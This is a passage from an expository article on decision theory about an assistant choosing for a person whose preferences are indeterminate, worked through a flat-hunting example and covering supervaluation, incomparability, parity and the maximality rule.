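# Acting for a person whose preferences are indeterminate: permissible choices and how they can add up to a sure loss

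## Serving a person whose preferences can be read in several ways

Acting for a person whose preferences are indeterminate is a problem in decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. One party, the assistant, chooses on behalf of another, the person served. The assistant may be a human being, such as a letting agent or a trustee, or a machine. The usual standard is to pick what the person served would prefer. But sometimes that person's behaviour and attitudes fit several accounts of what they prefer, and no further fact makes one of the accounts correct. An option can then be best on one account and worst on another, so the assistant can't use the standard to decide what to do.

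Philosophers know the problem from work on vagueness and the foundations of utility theory. Economists run into it when they try to measure the welfare of people who choose inconsistently. It also arises in AI, where engineers build systems that learn what a person wants from their behavior.

### Preferences, utilities and completeness

A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another and from the desire for a single thing. Mara prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea above coffee.

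There is less agreement about what a preference is. Many economists equate preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, think a preference is a judgement that explains the choice. A choice can be a mistake about one's own preferences only on the second view, and the rest of the subject relies on such mistakes being possible.

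Standard theory requires preferences to be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A for you, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Completeness, which matters more here, means that for any two options, you either prefer one or find them equally good.

If both conditions hold and the list of options is finite, you can represent the person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to tied ones. So far, these numbers show only the order of the options. Choices under risk require more, because someone deciding whether to gamble has to know how much better the prize is than the safe option.

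The standard way to measure this uses lotteries. Suppose you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then find the lottery between those two that you would consider exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets a utility of 3/4, which is the lottery's expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, here 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. The orthodox rule for choice under risk is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility.

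The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the numbers would describe the same preferences. Two utility functions therefore describe different preferences only if they rank some pair of options or gambles differently.

Completeness looks reasonable for similar options, such as investment portfolios, but much less so for options that have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, where it is questionable whether anyone must be able to rank the two outcomes. Many theorists answer that rationality constrains the judgements you hold but does not oblige you to hold one on every pair of options. A common compromise, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, is that incomplete preferences are fine as long as they can be completed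 without breaking the other rules. There may be more than one way to complete them.

### Working out what someone prefers

Nobody can observe a person's preferences directly. An assistant has to infer them from what the person does, what the person says, and assumptions about the mistakes the person makes.

Choices are the evidence most often used to infer what people prefer. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer preferences from sequences of choices. Researchers in both fields assume that people try to maximise expected reward, and ask which reward would make the observed behaviour sensible. This approach can work on large datasets. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off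 traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

People can also state their preferences in words, but *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points to evidence that they differ substantially in how well they can do this with an AI agent, and that these differences affect what they end up with. The form of the question matters too. Developers of AI systems usually collect preference data by showing people two alternatives and requiring them to pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that people then have no way to report that the alternatives are incomparable, so a perfectly rational respondent can look error-prone.

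The third ingredient is a theory of mistakes, which any inference from choices to preferences needs because people don't always choose what they prefer. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the most common such theory in AI is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliable the person is. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, their choices approach the optimal ones. The model treats errors as random noise, with big errors rarer than small ones, but real errors are often systematic. People anchor on irrelevant numbers and weigh losses more heavily than gains, and a model that treats such habits as noise will wrongly count them as preferences.

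### Why several accounts can survive

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

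Suppose a man always uses the stairs. He may like stairs and act on that preference, hate stairs but have a planner that reliably does the opposite of what he wants, or want nothing in particular and climb stairs mechanically. All three pairs of preferences and planner predict the same behavior, so watching him for longer does not help. Favoring simpler pairs does not rule out the last two either, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that such degenerate pairs are among the simplest available, and that reversing both the preferences and the planner in the sensible pair gives one that is about as simple.

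Nobody takes the stair-hater seriously, so people must be bringing their own assumptions about what it is reasonable to want and what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because no amount of observation yields them. The assumptions easily rule out absurd readings but are less help in close cases, since judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and sometimes within one person depending on the order of the questions.

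Sometimes a person's preferences look indeterminate only because the assistant lacks evidence. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and misperceives some of the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user mistakes one failure in five for a success. That user will behave exactly like a clear-sighted user whose option succeeds 60% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which user it is. But the observer can detect confirmation bias, where the user discounts bad news about a favourite option, by forcing a run of failures. A clear-sighted user will then give up on the option, while a biased one will stay with it. Where a test like this exists, the assistant is merely ignorant of the user's preferences and should consider running the test.

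The premise here is that sometimes there is nothing more to find out about what a person prefers. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues for this with the example of someone choosing a flat. They may care about size, commuting time and closeness to nature, each of which may be a precise quantity, and still have no exchange rate between them. If their attitudes do not contain one, studying those attitudes more carefully will not reveal it.

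Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that a rational person must have complete preferences. But this implies only that you ought to settle on some exchange rate. Neither the theory nor your existing attitudes need determine which one. The fallacy named in the paper's title is treating one of the candidate rates as your true preference before you have settled on one.

When several assignments of beliefs and desires fit everything about a person equally well, the usual verdict among philosophers of mind is that the truth is indeterminate between them, as Elliott (2021) reports in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. How often this happens is open to dispute. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* warns that if a person has a definite attitude and the interpreter's method fails to find it, the method is at fault. David Lewis, who helped to found this line of work, allowed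 for some real indeterminacy, as in the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but thought that rampant indeterminacy would show only that philosophers had missed some of the constraints on interpretation. The assistant's problem requires only that the facts leave some people's preferences open on some trade-offs.

Each remaining account is an admissible interpretation, meaning a utility function that assigns the person complete preferences and fits all the facts about the person as well as any other does.

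### Mara's flats

A small example makes this concrete enough to calculate with. Mara has asked an assistant to find her a flat. She cares about quiet and convenience, and each flat has a score for both, q and c. The value of a flat to her is

wq + (1 − w)c

where w is a number between 0 and 1, the weight she gives to quiet. If the assistant knew w, the rest would be arithmetic.

Two of Mara's past choices put limits on it. She once gave up 1 unit of convenience to gain 9 units of quiet. For that to have been worth it, 9w must be at least 1 − w, so w is at least 0.1. On another occasion she refused to give up 4 units of convenience for 1 unit of quiet. So w is at most 4(1 − w), which makes w at most 0.8. No reasonable view of Mara's mistakes treats either choice as a slip. (That is already a normative assumption, and so is the tidy formula. Without some such assumptions every w would be possible,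 and so would a Mara who hates quiet.)

Her other choices conflict. After a week of roadworks outside her window, she gave up 6 units of convenience for 4 of quiet, which requires a w of at least 0.6. After a week of late trains, she refused to give up 4 units of convenience for 6 of quiet, which requires a w of at most 0.4. No value of w fits both choices, so at least one was a mistake. If the roadworks distorted her judgement, w lies between 0.1 and 0.4. If the late trains distorted it, w lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If Mara exaggerates the importance of whatever has annoyed her lately, both choices went too far and w is somewhere in the middle.

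Each story makes a different assumption about what it means for Mara to think clearly, and no fact about her in the example settles which assumption is right. She had the facts about the flats correct both times, and she has no answer she would stand by when asked which week she was more herself. Every w from 0.1 to 0.8 is therefore admissible.

Software could still produce a single estimate of w. Fitting the Boltzmann model to these four choices with β set to 1 gives about 0.48. That figure comes largely from the assumption that Mara's slips are symmetrical noise, which is no better supported than the other explanations of her mistakes.

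Economists have a more cautious method, due to Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which Thoma (2020) defends in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. It discards a choice only when the person clearly misunderstood the options, for instance by believing a noisy flat to be quiet. It keeps all other choices, and where these conflict over two options, it leaves open which is better for the person. Decision analysts take a similar approach in robust ordinal regression, a technique for helping people rank complex options. A value function is compatible if it reproduces the comparisons the person has made, and the technique uses all compatible functions together, as *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) sets out. In *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024), one option is necessarily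 preferred to another if it is at least as good on all of these functions, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good on at least one.

Mara's interval works the same way, and it settles some comparisons. Suppose flat Y scores 0 for quiet and 10 for convenience. A flat with scores of (10, 9) beats Y whenever 10w exceeds 1 − w, or equivalently when w is above 1/11. Every admissible weight is above 1/11, so Mara determinately prefers the (10, 9) flat, and an assistant who picked Y over it would clearly be making a mistake.

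Now suppose that flat is gone, and the choice is between Y and flat X, which is perfectly quiet but far from everything, with scores of (10, 0). X is worth 10w to Mara and Y is worth 10(1 − w), so X is better if w is above 0.5 and Y is better if w is below 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, X is worth 8 and Y is worth 2, while at 0.1, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 9. Both weights are admissible, so Mara prefers X on some interpretations and Y on others, and nothing about her makes either group the right one.

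The landlord wants an answer by Friday. Which flat may the assistant choose? One rule permits either, since each is best on some reading of Mara that fits the facts, but there are competing rules. If the assistant keeps working for her, there will be other flats, offers to swap, and fees for swapping. This raises a second question, which is how the assistant can go wrong when every step is permissible. A series of choices, each defensible when the assistant makes it, can leave Mara with something worse, at every weight from 0.1 to 0.8, than what other choices would have given her.

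## What it means that no option is preferred: supervaluation, incomparability, indifference and ignorance

At a weight of 0.8 Mara prefers the quiet flat, X, and at a weight of 0.1 she prefers the convenient one, Y. This disagreement could mean that she is indifferent, that she has a preference the assistant has failed to find, that she has no preference, or that it is unsettled which preference she has. It helps to know which of these is true before looking for a rule for choosing, because they give the assistant different problems even though she might respond to the two flats in much the same way in each case.

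### Truth on every interpretation

Philosophers of vagueness have a standard method, called supervaluation, for reasoning with several admissible interpretations at once. They usually trace it to Bas van Fraassen (1966) and Kit Fine (1975). The way people use the word "bald", for example, doesn't fix an exact number of hairs, but many precise definitions would respect everything that usage does fix. Each of these definitions is a sharpening. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if the sharpenings disagree. The facts still rule out many definitions. As Williams (2014) points out in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, no acceptable sharpening counts a colour patch as red and an even redder patch as not red.

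For Mara, the sharpenings are the weights from 0.1 to 0.8. "Mara prefers X to Y" is true at every weight above 0.5 and false at the rest, so it is indeterminate. "Mara prefers Y to X" is indeterminate too. "Mara is indifferent between X and Y" is true only at 0.5, so it is also indeterminate.

The statement "X is at least as good for Mara as Y, or Y is at least as good for her as X" is determinately true, although neither half is determinately true. At a weight of 0.8 the first half is true, at 0.1 the second half is true, and at 0.5 both are, so at least one half is true at every weight. This result is characteristic of supervaluation. It can seem strange because there is no fact about which half is true, and we normally expect such a fact when one of two things is the case.

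In return, every statement that is true by classical logic alone stays true, because it is true at every weight. One example is "Either Mara prefers X to Y or she does not."

Williams also describes a way to add degrees of truth, where a statement's degree of truth is the share of sharpenings on which it is true. With infinitely many sharpenings, you need a measure, meaning a rule for how much each stretch of them counts. If equal stretches of w count equally, "Mara prefers X to Y" is true to degree 3/7, or about 0.43. You could also describe Mara by her exchange rate, w/(1 − w), which is the number of units of convenience she would give up for one unit of quiet. It runs from 1/9 to 4. If equal stretches of the exchange rate count equally, the degree of truth is about 0.77. Nothing about Mara favours one measure over the other, so it would be unwise to read much into either number.

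### The same set of functions in economics

Economists arrived at a similar structure by giving up the completeness axiom. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and hard to accept even as a standard for how people should be (quoted in Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2021, *Consequences of comparability*). A single utility function can't represent incomplete preferences, because it assigns every option a number and so ranks any two options as equal or one above the other.

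A set of utility functions can represent a person's indeterminate preferences, with one function for each coherent way of completing them. Doody describes this approach in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, citing Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) among others. The person prefers one option to another if every function ranks it higher, is indifferent if every function ranks the two equally, and has no preference if the functions disagree.

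If we put Mara's utility functions into such a set, she still prefers the flat with scores of (10, 9) to Y. The two approaches differ over X and Y. On the economists' reading, her preferences form an incomplete ordering. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, call two options incomparable when it is false that the first is at least as good as the second and false that the second is at least as good as the first. So the longer statement about Mara, which supervaluation makes determinately true, is false on this reading.

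The two readings use the same mathematics but disagree about what the functions represent. On the economists' reading, the functions together describe incomplete preferences. On the supervaluational reading, each function is a candidate for the complete truth about Mara's preferences, and nothing makes any one of them the correct one.

### Adding a small improvement

Suppose the council adds a weekly bus to the road outside X, raising the flat's convenience score from 0 to 1. The improved flat, X+, is worth 10w + (1 − w) to Mara, which is more than X is worth at every admissible weight. It beats Y whenever w is above 9/19, or about 0.47. So X+ still ranks above Y on some interpretations and below it on others, though there is slightly less disagreement than there was over X and Y.

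If Mara had been indifferent between X and Y, the bus would have settled the matter. Anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other as well. Joseph Raz made this the test for what he called incommensurability, by which he meant incomparability, and it is the core of what Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, call the most influential argument that such cases exist. The argument has three premises:

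1. Neither X nor Y is better than the other.
2. X+ is better than X.
3. X+ is not better than Y.

The second and third premises together imply that X and Y are not equally good. If the first premise is also true, none of the usual relations holds between them.

Here is how the test comes out for the four states Mara might be in.

| State | What is true of Mara | After X becomes X+ |
|---|---|---|
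| Indifference | X and Y are equally good for her | She prefers X+ to Y |
| Unknown preference | She prefers one flat, and the assistant does not know which | The assistant usually still does not know |
| Incomparability | She prefers neither, and they are not equally good for her | She usually still prefers neither |
| Indeterminacy | The interpretations disagree about which she prefers | They usually still disagree |

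The test distinguishes indifference from the other three states but does little to distinguish those three from one another. Suppose Mara's weight is 0.6 but the assistant cannot tell. X is then worth 6 to her, Y is worth 4 and X+ is worth 6.4. She prefers the quiet flat both before and after the improvement, but the assistant is unsure both times. To the assistant, this looks the same as the case where Mara has no settled weight.

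*Incomparability* and indeterminacy are equally hard to tell apart this way. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument does not establish incomparability in the strict sense, because words like "better" are vague and their vagueness could produce the same pattern. With Mara's numbers, the first premise is true only at a weight of exactly 0.5, and the third only at weights of 9/19 or less. No admissible weight makes both true, so the argument has a false premise on every interpretation. Each premise still seems hard to deny on its own, because it is not determinately true that X is better than Y, that Y is better than X, or that X+ is better than Y.

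If the convenience of X keeps rising, the interpretations stop disagreeing just below a score of 8.9, where even the interpretation that gives Mara a weight of 0.1 starts to rank X above Y. The size of the improvement needed roughly measures how far apart the interpretations are. If no improvement were enough, there would be no limits on how Mara trades quiet for convenience. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* also considers large improvements, after discussing a challenge to the argument from small ones. It argues that some options which combine a good feature with a bad one are not good, bad or even fairly neutral overall.

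### Why indeterminacy is not a kind of uncertainty

Assigning probabilities to the possible values of w is a mistake when w has no true value, though an assistant with a background in statistics may see this as the familiar problem of not knowing w. Williams shows why with an example adapted from Peter van Inwagen.

A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, and someone called Omega will come out. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. He can spend about 100 dollars now on an investment that will pay Omega thousands, or reject the offer and have a party. If Omega is Alpha, investing has a utility of 100 and rejecting 10. If Omega is someone else, investing has a utility of −100 and rejecting −90.

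In one version, the Cabinet has a 50% chance of leaving Alpha unharmed and otherwise replaces him with another person. The expected utility of investing is then 0, against −40 for rejecting, so he should invest. In the other version, the Cabinet makes just enough changes for it to be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. The four utilities are the same, but no probability replaces the 50%. Even if Alpha knows where every particle will end up, no discovery would tell him whether he will get the money.

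The degree of truth of "Omega is Alpha" does not measure how likely anything is, though he could use it as if it were a probability. Mara's case has the same difficulty. If she had a settled weight, the assistant could look for evidence about whether 0.43 or 0.77 was the more sensible probability that she prefers X, perhaps how much similar tenants care about quiet. If she has no settled weight, neither figure can be right or wrong, because there is no fact about whether she prefers X.

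### Broome's argument that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability

Supervaluation treats the disagreement between interpretations as vagueness, whereas Raz and many others hold that the options in at least some hard comparisons are incomparable. John Broome argued in 1997 that the two views cannot both be right, even about different cases.

His argument starts from what he calls a standard configuration, which Piggins and Salles set out. You keep one option fixed and compare it with a chain of options that get steadily better. Let Y be the fixed option. The chain starts with flats that have no convenience and very little quiet, rises through X, which has perfect quiet, and then adds convenience until it reaches a flat that scores 10 on both. At the bottom, every flat with a quiet score below 2.5 is worse than Y on all admissible weights. At the top, every flat with a convenience score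 above about 8.9 is better than Y on all of them. The dispute concerns the long stretch in between. Broome's argument about it goes like this:

1. "Better than Y" is vague. No exact point on the chain marks where flats start to be better than Y.
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that some flats in the middle are incomparable with Y. Each of these is definitely not better than Y and definitely not worse.
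3. Then somewhere between those flats and the definitely better ones there is a borderline flat, F. It is definitely not worse than Y, but it is unsettled whether it is better.
4. If Y is definitely not better than F, and F is not definitely not better than Y, then F is definitely better than Y. Broome calls this the collapsing principle.
5. So F is definitely better than Y. But F was supposed to be borderline, which is a contradiction.

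Given that "better than Y" is vague, we must reject the supposition in step 2, and for every option in the middle range it is vague whether that option is better than Y.

The first step looks safe because comparatives can be vague, even if "taller than David" is precise in a way that "tall" is not. Silk's *Comparative Vagueness* gives examples where it is unclear how much of a property makes for a difference. When a comparison balances quiet against convenience, the balancing is another obvious source of vagueness.

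The problem is the fourth step. F might be better than Y and can't be worse, so F seems to have an edge, and Broome thought an edge was enough. But Luke Elson found a counterexample, which Broome retells in his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*. For Elson's holidays, any large country is better than any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland, so the collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better. That requires France to be definitely large, but the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

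Broome now accepts that the principle is not true in every case, though he thinks it may hold in common ones. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) share his conclusion but are more critical of the principle. In *The case for comparability*, they imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, at a point when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The principle implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze but lighter than the original bronze plus the crown, as though only some of the crown had joined. Other philosophers have proposed a weaker principle, on which F must be either better than Y or equally good. Elson's case does not refute this version, which would still rule out incomparability, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it.

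Broome has another reason to favour vagueness, which does not depend on the principle. As you move up the chain, flats seem to get closer to being better than Y. Vagueness explains this easily, since X+ is better than Y on more of the interpretations than X is. In a zone of incomparability, all the flats have the same standing, definitely not better than Y and definitely not worse. Broome admits that one could rank the flats within that zone by other means, so this supports vagueness but does not prove it. Still, comparisons like Mara's are vague in any case, and anyone who thinks they also involve incomparability has to show what it adds.

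### Parity, and things a person will not trade

In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Ruth Chang argued that things with value are never incomparable, because two things can be on a par as well as better, worse or equally good. She thinks both sides have missed this possibility.

Chang's best-known argument for this also uses a chain. It starts with a novelist and a poet, neither of whom seems better than the other, although they don't seem equally good either. Each step replaces the novelist with a slightly worse one, until the novelist is so bad that the poet is clearly better, which makes the two comparable. She holds that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the original novelist must be comparable with the poet too. Since neither is better and they aren't equally good, a fourth relation must hold between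 them.

This looks much like the sorites paradox, in which adding one grain at a time never seems to turn a few grains of sand into a heap. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) examines the resemblance. If "comparable with the poet" is vague, the claim about small changes is as untrustworthy as the claim about single grains. Chang denies that it is vague but, as Piggins and Salles note, she concedes that her case isn't decisive.

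Chang's main objection to the vagueness view is that stipulation can settle borderline cases but not hard comparisons. If a man is borderline bald, you can settle the question by stipulating that he counts as bald. But if you can't tell whether investment banking or interior design would be the better career, stipulating that banking is better doesn't settle which one is. Chang calls what stays unresolved a resolutional remainder, and she insists that it has nothing to do with anxiety or high stakes. A teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's leaves the question just as open, even though hardly anything depends on it.

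The observation seems right, but it may not show that the case isn't vague. Imagine a clinic that treats only bald patients. A receptionist could decide by fiat whether a borderline patient is "bald", and we would still want to know whether that patient ought to be treated. Similarly, stipulating that Mara "prefers" X settles how we will use a word but leaves the two flats as they were. The remainder could come from the question of which flat ought to be chosen, which the stipulation doesn't answer.

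Chang also objects that supervaluation makes people too cautious about switching between options. She thinks a rational person can move between options that are on a par and end up with something worse than they could have had, whereas on the vagueness view at least one of those moves was a mistake.

Chang's parity is a relation between the values of things, whereas Mara's problem is about her attitudes. Doody keeps the two apart by using "ambivalence" for the state of mind of someone who neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Such a person need not believe anything about how the options' values are related. One could therefore accept parity between careers or paintings and still think that Mara's preferences are merely vague, or the other way round.

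Raz's defence of incomparability is closer to her situation, because it concerns what a person is willing to compare. He argued that some relationships partly consist in refusing to put a price on them. Someone willing to work out how much money an evening with their spouse is worth has misunderstood the relationship. If Mara refuses to say how large a saving in rent would make up for living far from her sister, the assistant should not assume that an answer exists and she is being difficult. On Raz's account, the refusal can be part of what she cares about. Vagueness does not obviously explain her refusal, since she may be clear that she will not make the trade.

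### The case for comparability

Some philosophers think that one of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) always holds. On the epistemic view, which Donald Regan defended in 1997, hard comparisons are hard because we don't know which relation holds. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue for a similar conclusion from the logic of comparative words. They defend a principle they call Comparability: if two things can be assessed for some quality, then at least one has it at least as much as the other does.

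Dorr and colleagues draw much of their evidence from inferences that seem indisputable. One is that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. That would not follow if the papers could be incomparable. Another is that if one person is healthy and a second is not, the first is healthier than the second. This inference would fail if two people could be incomparable in health while one was just healthy enough to count as healthy and the other fell just short. To save it, believers in incomparability would have to hold that no incomparable pair ever falls on opposite sides of the line, and likewise for "very healthy", "extremely healthy" and so on. Dorr and colleagues find this implausible. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer these arguments and maintain that incomparability remains possible.

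Many people would say that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they aren't equally funny either. Dorr and colleagues compare this with saying that a man with thinning hair is not bald but not not bald either. Nobody takes that as a refutation of logic. We hear "not" as "not definitely", and they suggest hearing the claims about the comedians the same way.

In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr and colleagues extend the argument to preferences. They hold that a person prefers one thing to another just when they like it more, since it would be very odd to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. "Likes more" is a comparative, so Comparability applies to it, and everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences. On their view, when we look inward and find no preference, we are mistaking not knowing which preference we have for not having one.

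This depends on what a preference is. Among philosophers who don't define preferences by behaviour, a popular view is that a preference is a judgement that one option is better. On that view, Mara can withhold judgement, so her preferences can be incomplete even if any two options are comparable in goodness. Dorr and colleagues reply that "I prefer vanilla to chocolate, although I'm not sure it's better" makes perfect sense. That is a fair point about ice cream, but it is less clear that it applies to someone deciding where to live, for whom working out what she prefers seems to be much the same task as working out what would be better for her.

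Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only the statement "Mara prefers X, or she prefers Y, or she is indifferent," which is already determinately true under supervaluation. Dorr and colleagues accept that comparatives are vague, and their defence leaves open several theories of vagueness. So one can accept that Mara has complete preferences and still hold that no fact settles what they are.

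### Is there a right answer to estimate?

The practical question for the assistant is whether there is a correct choice between X and Y that better evidence would help it find.

If Mara has a settled preference that is merely unknown, w has a true value. The assistant should put probabilities on its possible values and revise them as evidence comes in, as it would for any other unknown quantity. Gathering more evidence may be worthwhile, and a choice that turns out badly may have been a mistake that more research would have prevented.

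If X and Y are incomparable, there is no correct choice to find, so the assistant can stop investigating. Neither flat is better for Mara, so neither choice leaves her with a worse one. Parity has much the same result for a single choice, but Chang thinks that someone who faces options on a par can also commit to one of them and thereby create a new reason in its favour. Mara could commit herself to a quiet life, but it is not obvious that an assistant could do that for her.

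Dorr and colleagues argue that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do, since we ought to do what is best and exact ties are rare. A supervaluationist can accept this and still hold that Mara's preference between two flats is indeterminate. At each weight other than 0.5, exactly one flat is the right one, but it is X at some weights and Y at others, so neither is determinately the right one. An assistant who hears that a right answer exists may well try to estimate it, but the estimate will not converge.

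One way to avoid this result without giving up vagueness is epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which we don't know. On that theory, as Williams explains, one way of assigning truth and falsity is correct even in borderline cases. A probability for "Mara prefers X" would then be about something. It might still be of little use, because epistemicists usually think the exact boundaries are impossible to discover. If so, further evidence about Mara would not tell the assistant where the boundaries of her preferences lie.

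The views also differ on whether the assistant's choice is permissible. If you may choose either of two options unless the other is better, then both choices are definitely permissible when the flats are incomparable, but neither is when Mara's preferences are vague, as Broome observes. If the assistant picks X, it is indeterminate whether Y was better for Mara, and therefore whether picking X was permissible. Many writers on choice under indeterminacy prefer a rule that makes such choices definitely permissible, but they need an argument for it, since the definition of supervaluation does not provide one.

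### The edges of the set, and the gaps in it

The limits used so far for the admissible weights, 0.1 and 0.8, are not precise. The lower limit assumes that no reasonable account of Mara's mistakes includes her trade of 1 unit of convenience for 9 of quiet. But "reasonable" is vague, and a borderline reasonable account might allow that she gave up slightly too much convenience, which would admit a weight of 0.09.

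That small change matters for the flat with scores of (10, 9), which beats Y only when w is above 1/11, or about 0.091, and narrowly loses at 0.09. If it is vague whether 0.09 is admissible, it is also vague whether Mara determinately prefers the (10, 9) flat to Y, so the example is a slightly less clear case of a mistake. Dorr and colleagues make a similar point about degrees of belief. Some theorists replace a person's single probability with a set of probabilities because no precise number seems right, but Dorr and colleagues say it would be naive to expect a precise fact about which set is right.

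One could add a second layer of interpretations for what counts as an admissible interpretation, but its limits would also be vague. It is more useful for the assistant to check which conclusions depend on the exact limits. The choice between X and Y doesn't, because the interpretations disagree about it as long as there are admissible weights on both sides of 0.5. The (10, 9) flat is a close call, but a flat with scores of (10, 9.5) is safe unless the lower limit falls below about 0.048.

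Whether the set can have gaps is a separate question. The weights between 0.4 and 0.6 are in the set only because of the third story about Mara's choices, in which she exaggerates whatever has annoyed her lately. If her history rules that story out, the other two support only the weights from 0.1 to 0.4, if the roadworks misled her, and from 0.6 to 0.8, if the late trains did. Should the weights in between stay in the set?

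A mixture of interpretations is a weighted average of their utility functions. If every mixture of admissible interpretations were itself admissible, then admitting the functions for weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would mean also admitting their equal average, the function for a weight of 0.5. Isaac Levi, who worked on indeterminate beliefs and values, required sets of probabilities to contain their mixtures. Williams denies that this requirement makes sense when the set comes from indeterminacy, and calls it ad hoc. In the Cabinet case, Omega is the same person as Alpha on one admissible interpretation and someone else on another. He isn't half Alpha on any of them, so the facts don't support the preferences Alpha would have if he gave Omega's welfare half the usual weight.

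The same reasoning applies to Mara. If the only explanations that fit are that the roadworks misled her or that the trains did, then a weight of 0.5 is a compromise between two accounts of her and fits neither. When the third story was available, the middle weights were admissible because that story supported them, not because they were averages.

The economists' representation can't determine whether the middle weights belong in the set. If every function in a set ranks one option above another, so does every average of those functions, because an average of positive differences is positive. Adding these averages to the set therefore never changes which preferences are unanimous. Two assistants could agree on every comparison that Mara determinately makes and still disagree about whether to include the middle weights.

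The disagreement shows up once there are three flats. Suppose a flat Z becomes available with scores of (5.5, 5.5), so it is worth 5.5 to Mara at every weight. Y is worth at least 6 at weights of 0.4 or less, and X is worth at least 6 at weights of 0.6 or more. Z comes first only at weights between 0.45 and 0.55, where X and Y are both worth less than 5.5. If those weights are in the set, Z is the best flat on some admissible interpretations of Mara. If they are not, no admissible interpretation puts Z first, even though it is an obvious compromise.

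## Rules for a single choice when interpretations disagree

The assistant visits flat Z and finds it noisier and further from the shops than advertised. Its true scores are (4, 4), so it is worth 4 to Mara at every weight. X and Y are still available. In some cases below, a better compromise scoring (6, 6) replaces Z.

| Flat | Worth at w = 0.1 | Worth at w = 0.5 | Worth at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
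| X (10, 0) | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Y (0, 10) | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Z (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Most of the rules for such choices come from work on a related problem, in which a person has a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members' opinions together make up the person's beliefs. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) compares six of these rules. They also apply to Mara's choice because the value of a flat has the same formula as the expected value of a bet. A bet that pays q if it rains and c if it stays dry has an expected value of wq + (1 − w)c for someone who gives rain a probability of w.

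### Maximality

Under maximality, the assistant may choose an option unless Mara prefers one particular alternative to it on every admissible interpretation. X is better than Z only at weights above 0.4, and Y is better than Z only at weights below 0.6. Neither is better than Z on every admissible interpretation, so the assistant may choose Z. The assistant may also choose X or Y.

If Mara prefers one flat to another on every interpretation, choosing the worse one is a mistake. Seamus Bradley argues in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that any acceptable rule must forbid this, and that each stricter rule he considers has some further flaw. He treats maximality as a filter, like crossing the meat dishes off a menu, which doesn't imply that the remaining dishes are equally good. If X+, which is X with a bus service, becomes available alongside X and Y, maximality rules out X but not Y.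 If X and Y were equally good, it would rule out Y too.

Maximality permits too many options. For example, it permits choosing Y over a flat with scores of (10, 8.8), though few people would. Y is better than this flat only at weights between 0.1 and about 0.107, and even at 0.1 it leads by just 0.08. At a weight of 0.8, it is behind by 7.76. Bradley accepts that a similar example, involving bets on a coin of unknown bias, shows that maximality is too weak to be the whole of rational choice.

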